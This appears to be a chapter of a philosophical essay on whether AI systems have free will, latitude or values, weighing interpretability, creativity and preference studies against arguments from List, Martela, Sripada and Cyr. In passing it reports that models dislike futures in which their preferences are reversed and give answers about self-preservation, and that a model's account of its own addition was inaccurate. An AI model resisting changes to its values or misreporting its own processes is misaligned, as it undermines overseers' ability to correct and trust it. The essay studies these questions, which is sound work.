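Much of what a model can do also depends on writing out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of questions to measure how well models do when they must answer immediately. Models such as GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled about once a year since 2019, whereas METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is rough,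 but it suggests that models hold fairly little of a long piece of work in their internal activity and keep most of it in the text they write.

Ma and Rui's work gives some evidence of how far ahead that internal activity reaches. In ordinary prose, rather than couplets, they could not predict the word eight tokens ahead from it any better than from word frequency. A model can write a plan for the year 2050, since people have written many, but researchers have not yet established whether it can use a representation of the distant future to guide its own actions over a comparable period.

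### Reporting and changing internal states

Early evidence suggested that language models are bad at metarepresentation, which means representing one's own internal states. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, then asked how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But one set of its internal features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had determined its last digit, 5. The model combined the two to get 95. It had learned its explanation from text in which people describe addition, and the explanation didn't match what it had just done.

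*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports Anthropic's research on its newer models, is more favourable. The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model likely to produce a particular word later. These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and usually only about 25 are strongly active at once. The researchers compare them to the small part of people's mental activity that they can put into words.

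In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The activity pattern for soccer was present just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked what it detected. In most trials, it reported the concept they had planted, such as lightning. It didn't mention lightning earlier in its answer, so the pattern had not simply made it say the word.

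The researchers then checked whether these patterns had a special role in such reports. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part made up of these patterns, which was 6 or 7 per cent of the total, and the rest. In the naming task, swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

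Models can also change what they represent when told to. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it showed activity for "orange" partway through. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, it showed activity for "nine" and then "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. People similarly have trouble keeping a white bear out of mind when told not to think of one.

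This evidence is compatible with the model's poor explanation of how it adds. A person can often report a name that just came to mind without knowing how her brain retrieved it, and Sonnet 4.5 may likewise have access to some of its current contents but not to the processes that produced them. But the two studies tested different models, so newer models might also explain their methods better.

Sripada's account requires more. His examples involve desires, cravings, habits and principles, which last longer than a thought about oranges, and his agent decides for herself which ones to strengthen or give up. In the experiments, the researchers chose the concept and told the model what to do with it. They also improved a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but the researchers chose that change and carried it out.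 The experiments don't show whether a model would choose to alter a lasting disposition of its own and succeed, a question that arises only if the model has such dispositions.

### Many answers from one model, similar answers from many

Creative tasks provide the clearest examples of language models producing many options with little diversity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' responses to open-ended requests with no single right answer. In one case, the study asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. The study found that individual models repeated themselves and that models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers.

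In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests, such as naming unusual uses for an object. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how the answers were written.

A model asked for 20 metaphors in one request will probably produce 20 different ones, because it can avoid those it has already written. If it is asked for one metaphor in each of 20 separate conversations, many of the answers will probably repeat the same image, such as a river, because the same few metaphors are the most likely each time.

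A group of models can produce fewer distinct ideas than a group of people, even if each model produces more than each person. Suppose ten people each think of five ways to spend a holiday, and no two people share an idea. Together they have 50 ideas. If ten models each list the same 20 ideas, they have only 20 between them. A likely cause of such overlap is that companies train their models on much of the same text and then adjust them towards answers that people tend to rate highly.

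Similarity between models matters less to how free each one is than repetition by a single model does. Latitude concerns the range of options that one agent represents, so a "hivemind" of similar models doesn't imply that each model has few options. In the same way, the student's option of going to the beach is worth just as much if all her classmates have thought of it too. Repetition by a single model suggests that, when it has to act on its first idea, it will draw on a narrow range of options, even if it could have listed more. Morris and colleagues' experiments with food suggest that people have this weakness too.

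Systems that learn from their own experience may be less tied to familiar options. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It made new moves, and its developers argued that it had improved as they removed human input. But the rules of a board game define every legal move in advance, so AlphaZero only had to discover the value of moves that nobody had thought worth making. It did not have to think of an option outside a given set, as Odysseus did at Troy.

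### What tools add

Connecting a language model to a web browser or a robot arm makes more actions possible, but the model may not detect them. A tool can also add outcomes that have no value, such as the error messages in Song and colleagues' tests.

GPT-6 Astra turned some affordances into options for itself. Before each set of robot tasks, researchers let it study recordings of successful attempts and choose what to save. The model wrote instructions that divided each task into stages, stored examples of movements, and wrote short programs to calculate how the robot's joints should move. During the test, it used these programs to propose movements, which it then adapted to the scene. On four tasks with a humanoid robot, preparation raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* does not establish how much of the gain came from the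 programs rather than the instructions and examples.

The model's performance also depended on how it controlled the robot. It did worse when it had to specify the angle of every joint than when it could specify where the robot's hand should go. The robot's body was the same in both cases, and presumably so were most of the movements it could make. The difference was in how easily the model could represent those movements, which supports Sripada's distinction between affordances and options.

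Preparation helped less as tasks became less like the recorded ones. In another trial, without recordings, GPT-6 Astra struggled to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms worked, or where to place the robot's body to use them. Sripada thinks humans are extremely good at this. In the same trial, the simulated world kept running while the model deliberated, so the scene had sometimes changed by the time it acted, and an option it had been considering could be gone.

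### Which attributes the evidence supports

Tool use is the best supported of the five attributes, at least on tasks that resemble ones the system has seen. Long-range planning towards a goal set by someone else is also well supported, but it is less certain whether models build such plans from nested subgoals as flexibly as people do. Creativity is in dispute because models can list many options but keep returning to a few. Metarepresentation is also in dispute because models can report some of what they currently represent but have described their own processes wrongly. Researchers have not tested whether a model can set out to change its own lasting desires or habits. They also have not measured a planning horizon in Sripada's sense, although many people mistake the task horizon for one.

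Any one system also may not have all these abilities, since researchers found them in different models. The candidate rhymes come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reports of planted concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the longest tested plans from GPT-5 and the tools from GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may well combine these abilities, but a profile that combines each model's best result could describe an agent that doesn't exist. With the partial exception of the rhymes, the experiments show much more about what these systems can do than about which alternatives they represent when they choose.

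## Arguments that AI systems choose freely

Researchers have had little success finding the courses of action that a language model rejected. Some philosophers think we can decide whether an AI system has free will without finding them, by asking whether treating the system as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior well. Christian List (2025) gives the most developed argument of this kind in *Can AI systems have free will?* He does not claim that any current system has free will, but he thinks the idea is much less far-fetched than most people suppose.

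### Three conditions

According to List, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He bases these conditions on how people judge one another in ordinary life and in court. A judge distinguishes someone who planned a crime from a sleepwalker who caused harm. The judge doesn't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature, or whether she controlled everything that shaped her character.

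Unlike compatibilists who follow Frankfurt, List holds that free will requires alternative possibilities. He thinks Martin Luther had the option of backing down but firmly rejected it because it would have meant abandoning his values.

List adapts Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* to test whether a system meets the conditions. Taking this stance means explaining and predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that anything we can predict usefully and extensively in this way is an intentional system by definition. List thinks this makes agency too much a matter of interpretation. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

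### Beliefs and goals

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. These definitions don't require consciousness, so a machine could satisfy them. But a language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests it has no stable beliefs and merely produces text that fits the prompt.

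List's reply draws on the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Developers train language models to predict text, but an accurate map of the world might help models do that, just as it helps a person plan a trip from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model has such a map is largely an empirical question. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

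A system's internal representations are better evidence of beliefs than of desires, because a system can represent where Toronto is without wanting to go there. Evidence of goals comes mostly from behaviour, such as trying again when a first attempt fails.

List argues that a system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. This is his answer to critics who might say that talk of goals is only shorthand for what the algorithm does. An engineer can describe a computer by the electricity flowing through its chips or by the software running on it, and the first description doesn't make the second false. Likewise, a person is both a biological system and someone who keeps her promises.

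### Alternatives above a deterministic mechanism

List argues that explaining an agent's behaviour by its goals assumes that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter could have chosen another, and that the voter evaluated the parties in some way and picked one on that basis. People explain the behaviour of machines similarly. When they ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it drove on *instead of* stopping.

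The obvious objection is that a deterministic computer never has more than one possible next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a simple system has four detailed states, and its program always takes it from a1 to b and from a2 to c:

```
Detailed level:    a1 leads to b
                   a2 leads to c

Level of agency:   a1 or a2 = "deliberating"
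                   b        = "turns left"
                   c        = "turns right"
```

List holds that free will requires alternatives at the level of agency, so determinism in the hardware doesn't rule out free will. For example, a system in hardware state a1 can only turn left, but if we know only that the system is deliberating, it may turn either way.

An incompatibilist will reply that the system really is in either a1 or a2, and that the other future seems open only because the description omits which. Many things are open in this sense. The description "the coin is spinning" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the details of the spin determine the result. List can fairly answer that a coin is not an agent and so fails his first condition. But then the levels argument adds little to the case for free will unless we already have reason to think the system is an agent.

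Greedy John raises a harder problem. A description of him as an agent would include his preference for more money and his beliefs about what each action would earn him, and together these seem to leave only one action possible. List accepts that free choices can be predictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, because he always does, but he thinks he could order something else each time, which fits how people ordinarily talk. But the alternative here comes from the assumption that someone who chooses has more than one option. It can't come from missing detail, since his friends know enough to predict his order. The levels argument answers one objection to this assumption but doesn't show that it is true.

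### Intentions that make a difference

For causal control, List requires two counterfactuals to be true of a mental state and the action it causes:

1. If the agent had not had the state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had had the state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

Suppose List raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had sat in a different chair. The exact state of his neurons explains the action less well than his intention does, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently but he had still intended to vote yes.

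This is close to the control condition. Like McCarthy's formulas, though, it doesn't clearly exclude Luke, the agoraphobic man, because his desire to stay inside meets both counterfactuals. List says that people who act under a compulsion fail his conditions. To get that result, he needs to say either that Luke has no alternative or that a person's evaluations must make the difference.

For an AI system, the question is whether its representations and goals explain its actions better than the details of its algorithm do. The rhyming experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to testing both counterfactuals, because researchers suppressed and added representations of planned words, and the line endings often changed accordingly. In this small way, a representation made the difference to what the model did. Nobody has shown the same for a goal that a system pursues over hours of work.

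### How good the explanation has to be

List (2024), in the first draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, set a more demanding standard. He changed it in March 2025 and adjusted it again in August:

| Version | General standard | Standard he applied to the chess computer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Treating the system as a chooser is indispensable for explaining it | Indispensable |
| March 2025 | There are good explanatory reasons to treat it as a chooser | Superior to other explanations |
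| August 2025 | There are good explanatory reasons to treat it as a chooser | Clearly superior to other explanations |

The original standard made free will depend on what scientists can't yet do. If neuroscientists learned to predict everything a person did without mentioning her goals, explanations based on her goals would no longer be indispensable, although nothing about her would have changed. She would still qualify under the later standard, as long as those explanations remained clearly better. The later standard also admits more AI systems, because it doesn't require every other explanation to fail.

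### The chess computer

A chess computer evaluates its legal moves with an *objective function*, a formula that encodes its goal, and plays the move that scores highest. McCarthy concluded that it has free will in his sense. List concludes that we shouldn't attribute free will to it, because we could equally well describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that maps each position to exactly one next position. This description mentions no agent, choice or alternative, and by some standards it is simpler. List compares the computer to a thermostat, which we could call an agent that wants the room to be warm but can fully explain as a mechanical device.

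List notes in a footnote that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. Chess has too many positions to list in a table, so in practice we would have to say that the computer plays whichever move scores highest, which is the description List wanted to replace. We could read the program's code instead, but it contains instructions for comparing moves, and for McCarthy that comparison is what makes the program free.

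Explaining a program by its goal also lets us predict what it would do if someone reversed its preferences, which a table of its previous moves would not. List's reason for excluding the chess computer therefore looks weak. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that explanatory success is only evidence of free will. On that view, a system that we can explain without mentioning choice may still make choices, just as someone without a driving licence may still be able to drive. List's stronger objection is that calling the computer free would credit it with richer mental capacities than it plausibly has. But that is a reason to require more for freedom than comparing options, and it would apply even if the best available description of the computer said that it makes choices.

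The philosopher John Maier also reached a more favourable verdict on game-playing programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023). He uses decision theory, the formal study of choice, to define free will as regularly facing several options and really choosing among them. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, he thinks a dolphin meets this condition when it settles which of several routes to take, whereas outside forces settle a rolling rock's path.

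Maier then argues by analogy with his own chess playing. He considers several moves and picks one, and AlphaZero appears to do the same. He sees no good reason to dismiss this appearance. A calculator given "4 + 4" has no option but to answer "8", whereas AlphaZero relies largely on trained neural networks, not on a simple procedure of that kind. If being "programmed" in some looser sense ruled out free will, people might lack it too, since we can't inspect the low-level workings of our own brains either.

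Maier calls the argument inductive and inconclusive. Appearances alone give it little support, because McCarthy's lookup table would also appear to choose its moves. AlphaZero has a better claim to choosing than the table does because it searches through possible moves, as its developers know from having built it.

### Simpler explanations of language models

List suggests that we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that we couldn't, in practice, explain it without mentioning intentions. But treating the system as an agent also has to explain its behavior well, because complexity alone can't be enough. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a hurricane, yet meteorologists don't explain hurricanes by attributing intentions to them.

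We can describe a language model without mentioning agency in at least two ways. One is to list all its parameters and the calculations it performs with them. This description is exact, but it contains billions of numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from it about why the model gave one answer instead of another. The other is to say that the model continues text in ways that resemble its training data. This description is much easier to use and is sometimes all we need. For example, it explains why so many models compare time to a river without assuming that any of them wants to.

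When GPT-6 Astra controlled robots, it often noticed that a movement had failed and tried again. Someone who assumes that the model was trying to finish the task can predict these retries for many kinds of failure, while someone who knows only that it continues text would have to work out each case separately.

We could compare two explanations of a system's behavior by how much probability each gives to what the system does. If one gives every step a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the first gives 1.5 times as much probability to a single step, but about 58 times as much to a sequence of ten. A small advantage at each step could therefore make one explanation clearly better over a long task.

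A model's goals won't always be the best explanation of its behaviour. The model that readily switched to an inserted second choice may have been following the latest suggestion rather than preferring its first choice. A language model may therefore meet List's standard on some tasks and not on others. He allows for this, since he says only that a system has free will during phases when it is making choices.

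In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that depends less on explanation. They count a system as an agent only if its history, adaptable repertoire of behaviour and surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and its actions and goals influence them in turn. They argued that the language models of the time did not meet this standard, but that a system combining them with other components might.

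### Voyager and Spitenik

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in a 2025 paper that systems of this combined kind already have free will. His two examples are Voyager and Spitenik, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to break large goals into smaller tasks, judge its own performance and change its plans. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how it also builds a library of skills through its own experiments. Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* says that Martela gave it the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

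Martela applies List's three conditions to both systems. He argues that the only viable way to explain either one is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have *functional free will*, which a system has if an observer can't understand its behaviour without treating it as making free choices. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List would drop this contrast because it makes functional free will sound inferior to a physical kind, which he thinks doesn't exist, since free will exists only at the level of agency.

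Martela's phrase "the only viable way" is too strong for Voyager. Engineers designed its cycle of planning, acting and checking, and someone who knows the cycle can explain a lot of what it does. But explaining why it went looking for iron at a particular moment would probably require mentioning what it was trying to make. That falls short of Martela's claim, though it may be enough for List's current standard.

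Spitenik adds no evidence, because its author decided how it behaves. The example shows at most that people would find it natural to treat such a drone as making choices, and Maier warns against relying on this. He uses drones and marionettes as examples of things we can usefully describe as choosing even though they aren't agents. He may have had simpler drones in mind, but he is right that we need to know whether the description is true as well as useful.

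### Options in the system and options in the explanation

Even if a system is an agent, it may not represent the options that we use to explain its choice. Someone could say that a thermostat chose to turn the heating on instead of leaving it off, but the thermostat at most registers a temperature. Similarly, we might say that a self-driving car chose the motorway over the coast road whether it compared 3,000 routes or reused an answer stored the day before.

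This is not a problem for List, because he doesn't require an agent to hold its alternatives in mind. On his account, evaluating options can be anything from slow deliberation to a fast, instinctive response. But this means that an agent can have free will in his sense without having an option set. For example, when a model picks the better of two routes, it is natural to explain this by saying that it preferred that route. Sion's probe found no trace of the other route, but we can give this explanation even if the model never represented it.

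When goals and options explain a system's behaviour well, that is better evidence that the system has those goals than that it considered those options. If a system keeps reaching the same result from different starting points and after different setbacks, something in it probably keeps track of that result. But explanations that mention quite different alternatives can fit the same behaviour equally well. To find out which alternatives the system compared, researchers have to look at its code or intervene on its internal activity.

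### Thresholds and degrees

List's three conditions set a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. He adds that systems above it can differ in how rich their agency is, how wide their choices are and how much control they have, and that judgements of free will may therefore come in degrees. This resembles Timothy O'Connor's view, which also combines a threshold with a scale.

List gives no way to combine the three dimensions into one score for systems above the threshold. As with Chai and Railton's profiles, many pairs of systems therefore could not be ranked overall unless someone decided, for example, how much extra control makes up for a narrower choice.

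We also can't rank how free systems are by how well we can explain them as agents. Greedy John is far easier to explain this way than the student, so by that measure he would count as freer than she is.

A threshold account can support a ranking by degree only if it comes with a separate measure. Latitude could be that measure for agents that care about things, and List's conditions would then determine which agents it applies to.

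### From free will to responsibility

List thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. He uses the concept of free will to describe and explain what an agent does, whereas calling an agent responsible is a moral judgement about it. Responsibility also requires the capacity to think in moral terms. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but they largely lack this capacity, so we don't hold them morally responsible. He thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility. Maier also treats responsibility as a separate question from free will.

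Martela also says that free will is only one condition of responsibility. Aalto University reports his view that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, and that developers must give their systems a moral compass from the start. In an interview with ZME Science, he compared an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible for training it or keeping it out of such situations. He said we can likewise blame the drone, while its developer carries the main responsibility.

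People scold a dog to change what it does next, but few would say that the dog shares its owner's guilt. The comparison therefore supports correcting an AI system's behaviour, but not shifting any of its developer's responsibility to the system.

Corporations are a precedent for holding an artificial agent responsible. List argues that well-organised companies pursue goals, choose among options and control what they do. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that companies act freely and are morally responsible for their actions. If she is right, an agent doesn't need a biological brain to be responsible. But a company is made up of people who can think about right and wrong on its behalf, while an AI system would need that capacity itself.

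Some critics think free will requires consciousness as well. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites research suggesting that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. The research also suggests that emotions such as guilt, pride and regret play a part in this. List regards consciousness as a separate matter, because a being could in principle make and control choices without experiencing anything. The research counts against his claim that his conditions capture the commonsense idea of free will, but it doesn't show that free will requires consciousness, since most people could be wrong about that.

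### From agency to moral standing

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. This differs from responsibility, since a newborn has moral standing but isn't responsible for anything.

Some have argued that agency might give an AI system moral standing, though List doesn't claim this about free will. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe how an AI system could gain moral standing either by becoming conscious or by having *robust agency*, the ability to set and pursue goals using states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument from agency has two premises. The first is that robust agency is enough for moral standing. The second is that certain kinds of planning, reasoning and action selection are enough for robust agency, and that some AI systems will have them in the near future.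 They claim only that there is a realistic possibility that both premises are true, and that this is reason enough for companies to start preparing.

People who believe that only beings with feelings have moral standing will reject the first premise. They will say that a system can't be worse off when its plans fail if nothing can feel good or bad to it. A defender of the premise can reply that people often care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die, and that frustrating such aims can be wrong. But that example involves beings who can feel, so it doesn't show that aims would matter in a being that felt nothing.

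Corporations are another problem for the first premise. If List is right that they have beliefs, goals and intentions, they may count as robust agents too. Yet few people think that closing a company wrongs the company itself, rather than its workers, owners and customers. A defender of the premise could require more of a robust agent, such as the ability to reflect on its goals and endorse them. But then an AI system could meet List's three conditions for free will without having moral standing.

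An agent with more options also need not have greater moral standing. Sripada's yogi has far less latitude than the student, but hurting him would be no less wrong.

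## The objection that an AI system's options express no values of its own

If the student asks a chatbot how to spend her free week, it can list a hundred plans in a few seconds. On Sripada's account, these plans may not make the chatbot any freer. The yogi has very little latitude because he cares about only one thing, so an agent that cared about nothing would have none.

Sripada's essay compares humans with other animals and does not discuss machines, but his view is easy to extend to them:

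1. An agent's latitude consists of its opportunities to express itself in action.
2. An action expresses an agent only if it comes from something the agent cares about.
3. AI systems care about nothing.
4. Therefore, AI systems have no latitude, however many plans they generate.

This argument applies however well a system plans. Sripada's space of options has one axis for each care, so the space of a system with no cares has no axes, and its plans are all at zero distance from each other. The same plans may matter a great deal to someone else. If the chatbot suggests painting a mural at the children's hospital, which the student had never thought of, her latitude grows while the chatbot's stays at zero.

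### What it would take to care

Caring about something, in Sripada's sense, requires both a stable preference and an intrinsic commitment, like the one that gets a student up at six to see an exhibition. A person can, for example, prefer tea to coffee for fifty years without caring much about either.

It is less clear whether caring has to involve feeling. Frankfurt thought that a person who cares about something is vulnerable to loss when that thing is harmed. If loss means only that the person's aims fail, a machine could be vulnerable too, but if the loss has to be felt, only a conscious being can care. Some philosophers also tie caring to an organism's need to keep itself alive.

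Sripada's essay doesn't settle the question, but his measure doesn't use feelings. If two agents had the same commitments and options but only one felt anything, their options would occupy the same positions in the space, so the measure would give them equal latitude. The account therefore seems to require only commitments that work as cares do, not felt concern. Someone who thinks commitments require feeling will disagree, and experiments on a system's choices won't resolve that disagreement.

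Animals also make it hard to set the standard very high. Sripada says that simple animals have "sharply limited latitude", which implies that they have some. A rat's interest in food is hardly a commitment like the student's commitment to painting. If that interest is enough to give the rat a little latitude, a machine might meet the same standard. If it isn't, the rat has no latitude either, so latitude is no reason to rank it above the chatbot.

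### Evidence of consistent preferences

The claim that AI systems care about nothing can be partly tested, because a system with no consistent preferences could hardly have lasting commitments. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the pairs in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first outcome would look indifferent.

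They then looked for a single set of values that would predict all of a model's choices. Their formula treats the value of each outcome as varying randomly around an average:

```
Chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

μ  = the average value of an outcome to the model
σ² = how much that value varies
Φ  = the function that turns the result into a probability
     (the cumulative normal distribution)
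```

For example, if the average value of x is 1 higher than that of y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better a single set of values predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

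Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of two things that caring requires. The first is distinguishing means from ends. In 20 scenarios where an earlier state made a good or bad result more likely, larger models tended to value the earlier state according to what it would probably lead to. The second is making decisions that reflect one's values. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

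This is good evidence that large models' answers follow a consistent pattern, but answering consistently falls well short of caring about the outcomes. A list of cities ranked by population also contains no cycles, yet it expresses no preference. A model could have learned how people usually rank outcomes and reproduce that ranking without being committed to any of them. The model also gives up nothing by naming a painting, whereas the student loses sleep to see one.

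### Evidence that preferences change with the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences persist when the task changes. They asked five models the same questions, both as standalone questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and they made over 1.2 million choices.

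In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of tasks. If the task made no difference, about 5 per cent of the 300 comparisons should have been statistically significant by chance, but 37 per cent were. Even for life expectancy and democracy, which have more objective answers, the figure was 31 per cent.

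The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most changeable, with 33 of 60 comparisons significant. The small Llama-3.1-8B had only 15. Greater capability may therefore make a model's preferences more coherent within one setting without making them steadier across settings.

In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like those in the earlier study. The broad ranking of categories stayed much the same from task to task, but the ranking within categories often changed. The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another also changed, by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of that size would turn 10 to 1 into roughly 4 to 1 or 25 to 1. Trhlik and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity in subjective decisions about matters such as harm, self-preservation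 and fairness between groups, which are among the decisions most likely to reveal anything a model cares about.

Other studies found similar problems. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested choices between short-term and long-term options in 30 models. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points depending on how the researchers described the situation, while others' barely changed. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

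One could reply that a model writing a Reddit post is choosing what such a post would say, just as a novelist gives her characters opinions she doesn't share. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, but asking for a first-person video script comes close. The models might therefore have steady values that these tasks conceal. Those values would be hard to identify. Asking the question on its own doesn't reveal them, because the answers then formed a distinct pattern rather than an average of the answers in the other formats.

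People also say different things in different settings. The student may praise biochemistry in her application to medical school and painting when she is with her friends. But her week has limited hours, and how she spends them is evidence of what she cares about. A model's answer in one conversation rarely limits what it can choose in another. A system would give better evidence of caring if it kept protecting the same thing across many tasks, without being told to, even when this meant giving up other things it usually favours.

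The broad order of models' preferences survived the change of task, so the results so far don't show that those preferences are noise. At most, the results are evidence that a model has a few lasting preferences that could be cares, not the hundreds of separate ones that a ranking of 500 outcomes might suggest.

### Goals that come from someone else

Even if a system had lasting commitments, they might not be its own. Developers decide how to train a model, and users tell it what to do. But a person with a job also pursues goals that other people set. The student clears tables because the cafeteria manager asks her to, but she took the job to stay at college, so her work still expresses something she cares about.

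A model would be in a similar position if it had a lasting commitment to being helpful and took on each user's goals for that reason. But if helpfulness were its only care, it would be like the yogi. Even if it carried out a thousand different requests, each action would express the same care. On Sripada's account, a perfectly obedient system would therefore have very little latitude, even if it really cared about obeying.

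Developers also don't choose all of a model's values. For example, presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that its model should value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training data is a major source of models' preferences, since these become more similar as models get larger. But a preference isn't the model's own just because developers didn't plan it.

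The *manipulation argument* is meant to show that the origin of an agent's values matters. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth was selfish and rather cruel at school, but she worked for years to become kind. Chuck worked just as hard to stop feeling guilty about torturing animals. One night, while Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and replaces them with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over she finds it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him.

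Beth acts on her own evaluations and wholeheartedly endorses what she does, yet many people think she doesn't act freely. Some philosophers use cases like hers against compatibilism. They argue that a manipulated person doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else whose actions result from causes beyond her control, so if Beth isn't free, nobody in a deterministic world is free.

Part of what is disturbing about Beth's case is that she loses the values she had worked for. A new model has no values to lose, so training it to value honesty is more like another of Mele's cases than like what the psychologists did to Beth. In that case, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the person who grows from it will, thirty years later, think carefully and then do exactly what she planned. Nobody erases his values, but the goddess chose them with a purpose in mind.

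### Whether unchosen values rule out freedom

Cyr replies that nobody chooses the character from which they first act. Suppose a person could act freely today only if she had freely shaped her character yesterday. She would then have had to shape yesterday's character freely the day before, and so on back to a time before she existed. If people are ever free, they must be able to act freely from a character they didn't choose. Cyr concludes that even Beth acts freely, though less so than an ordinary adult, who has had more say in what she is like.

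He illustrates this with Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Brain damage leaves Mark unable to enjoy anything until a doctor gives him an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes almost everything, because between them the men liked almost everything. He then learns to adjust his preferences and uses this ability to fall in love. He worries that the choice isn't really his, but decides that everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit. The implant resembles a language model, which developers train on the writing of a vast number of people.

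Cyr argues that being designed would not make an AI system less free, provided it met the conditions that make people free. He takes these conditions from Harry Frankfurt, who required an agent to have desires about its desires. Someone who wants both to exercise and to relax, for instance, may want to act on the desire to exercise. Cyr's example of a machine that meets this condition is Andrew, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story who asks a court for his freedom.

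Current models show something faintly like such desires. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences would be reversed, and found that larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the preference was strong. So in a sense these models had preferences about their preferences. But the evidence comes from the same kind of questions as before, and models' answers about self-preservation, among other subjects, depend heavily on the task.

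Cyr successfully rebuts the claim that getting its values from someone else is enough to make a designed system unfree. But his reply doesn't show that any actual system has values, because Andrew is a fictional robot whom Asimov wrote to care about his freedom.

On Cyr's view, a person also becomes freer as she examines and reshapes the character she started with. A model has less opportunity to do this if its developer can keep changing its values. Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Parents have nothing like this power over a grown child. If the psychologists returned every month to adjust Beth's values, she would have little chance to make them her own.

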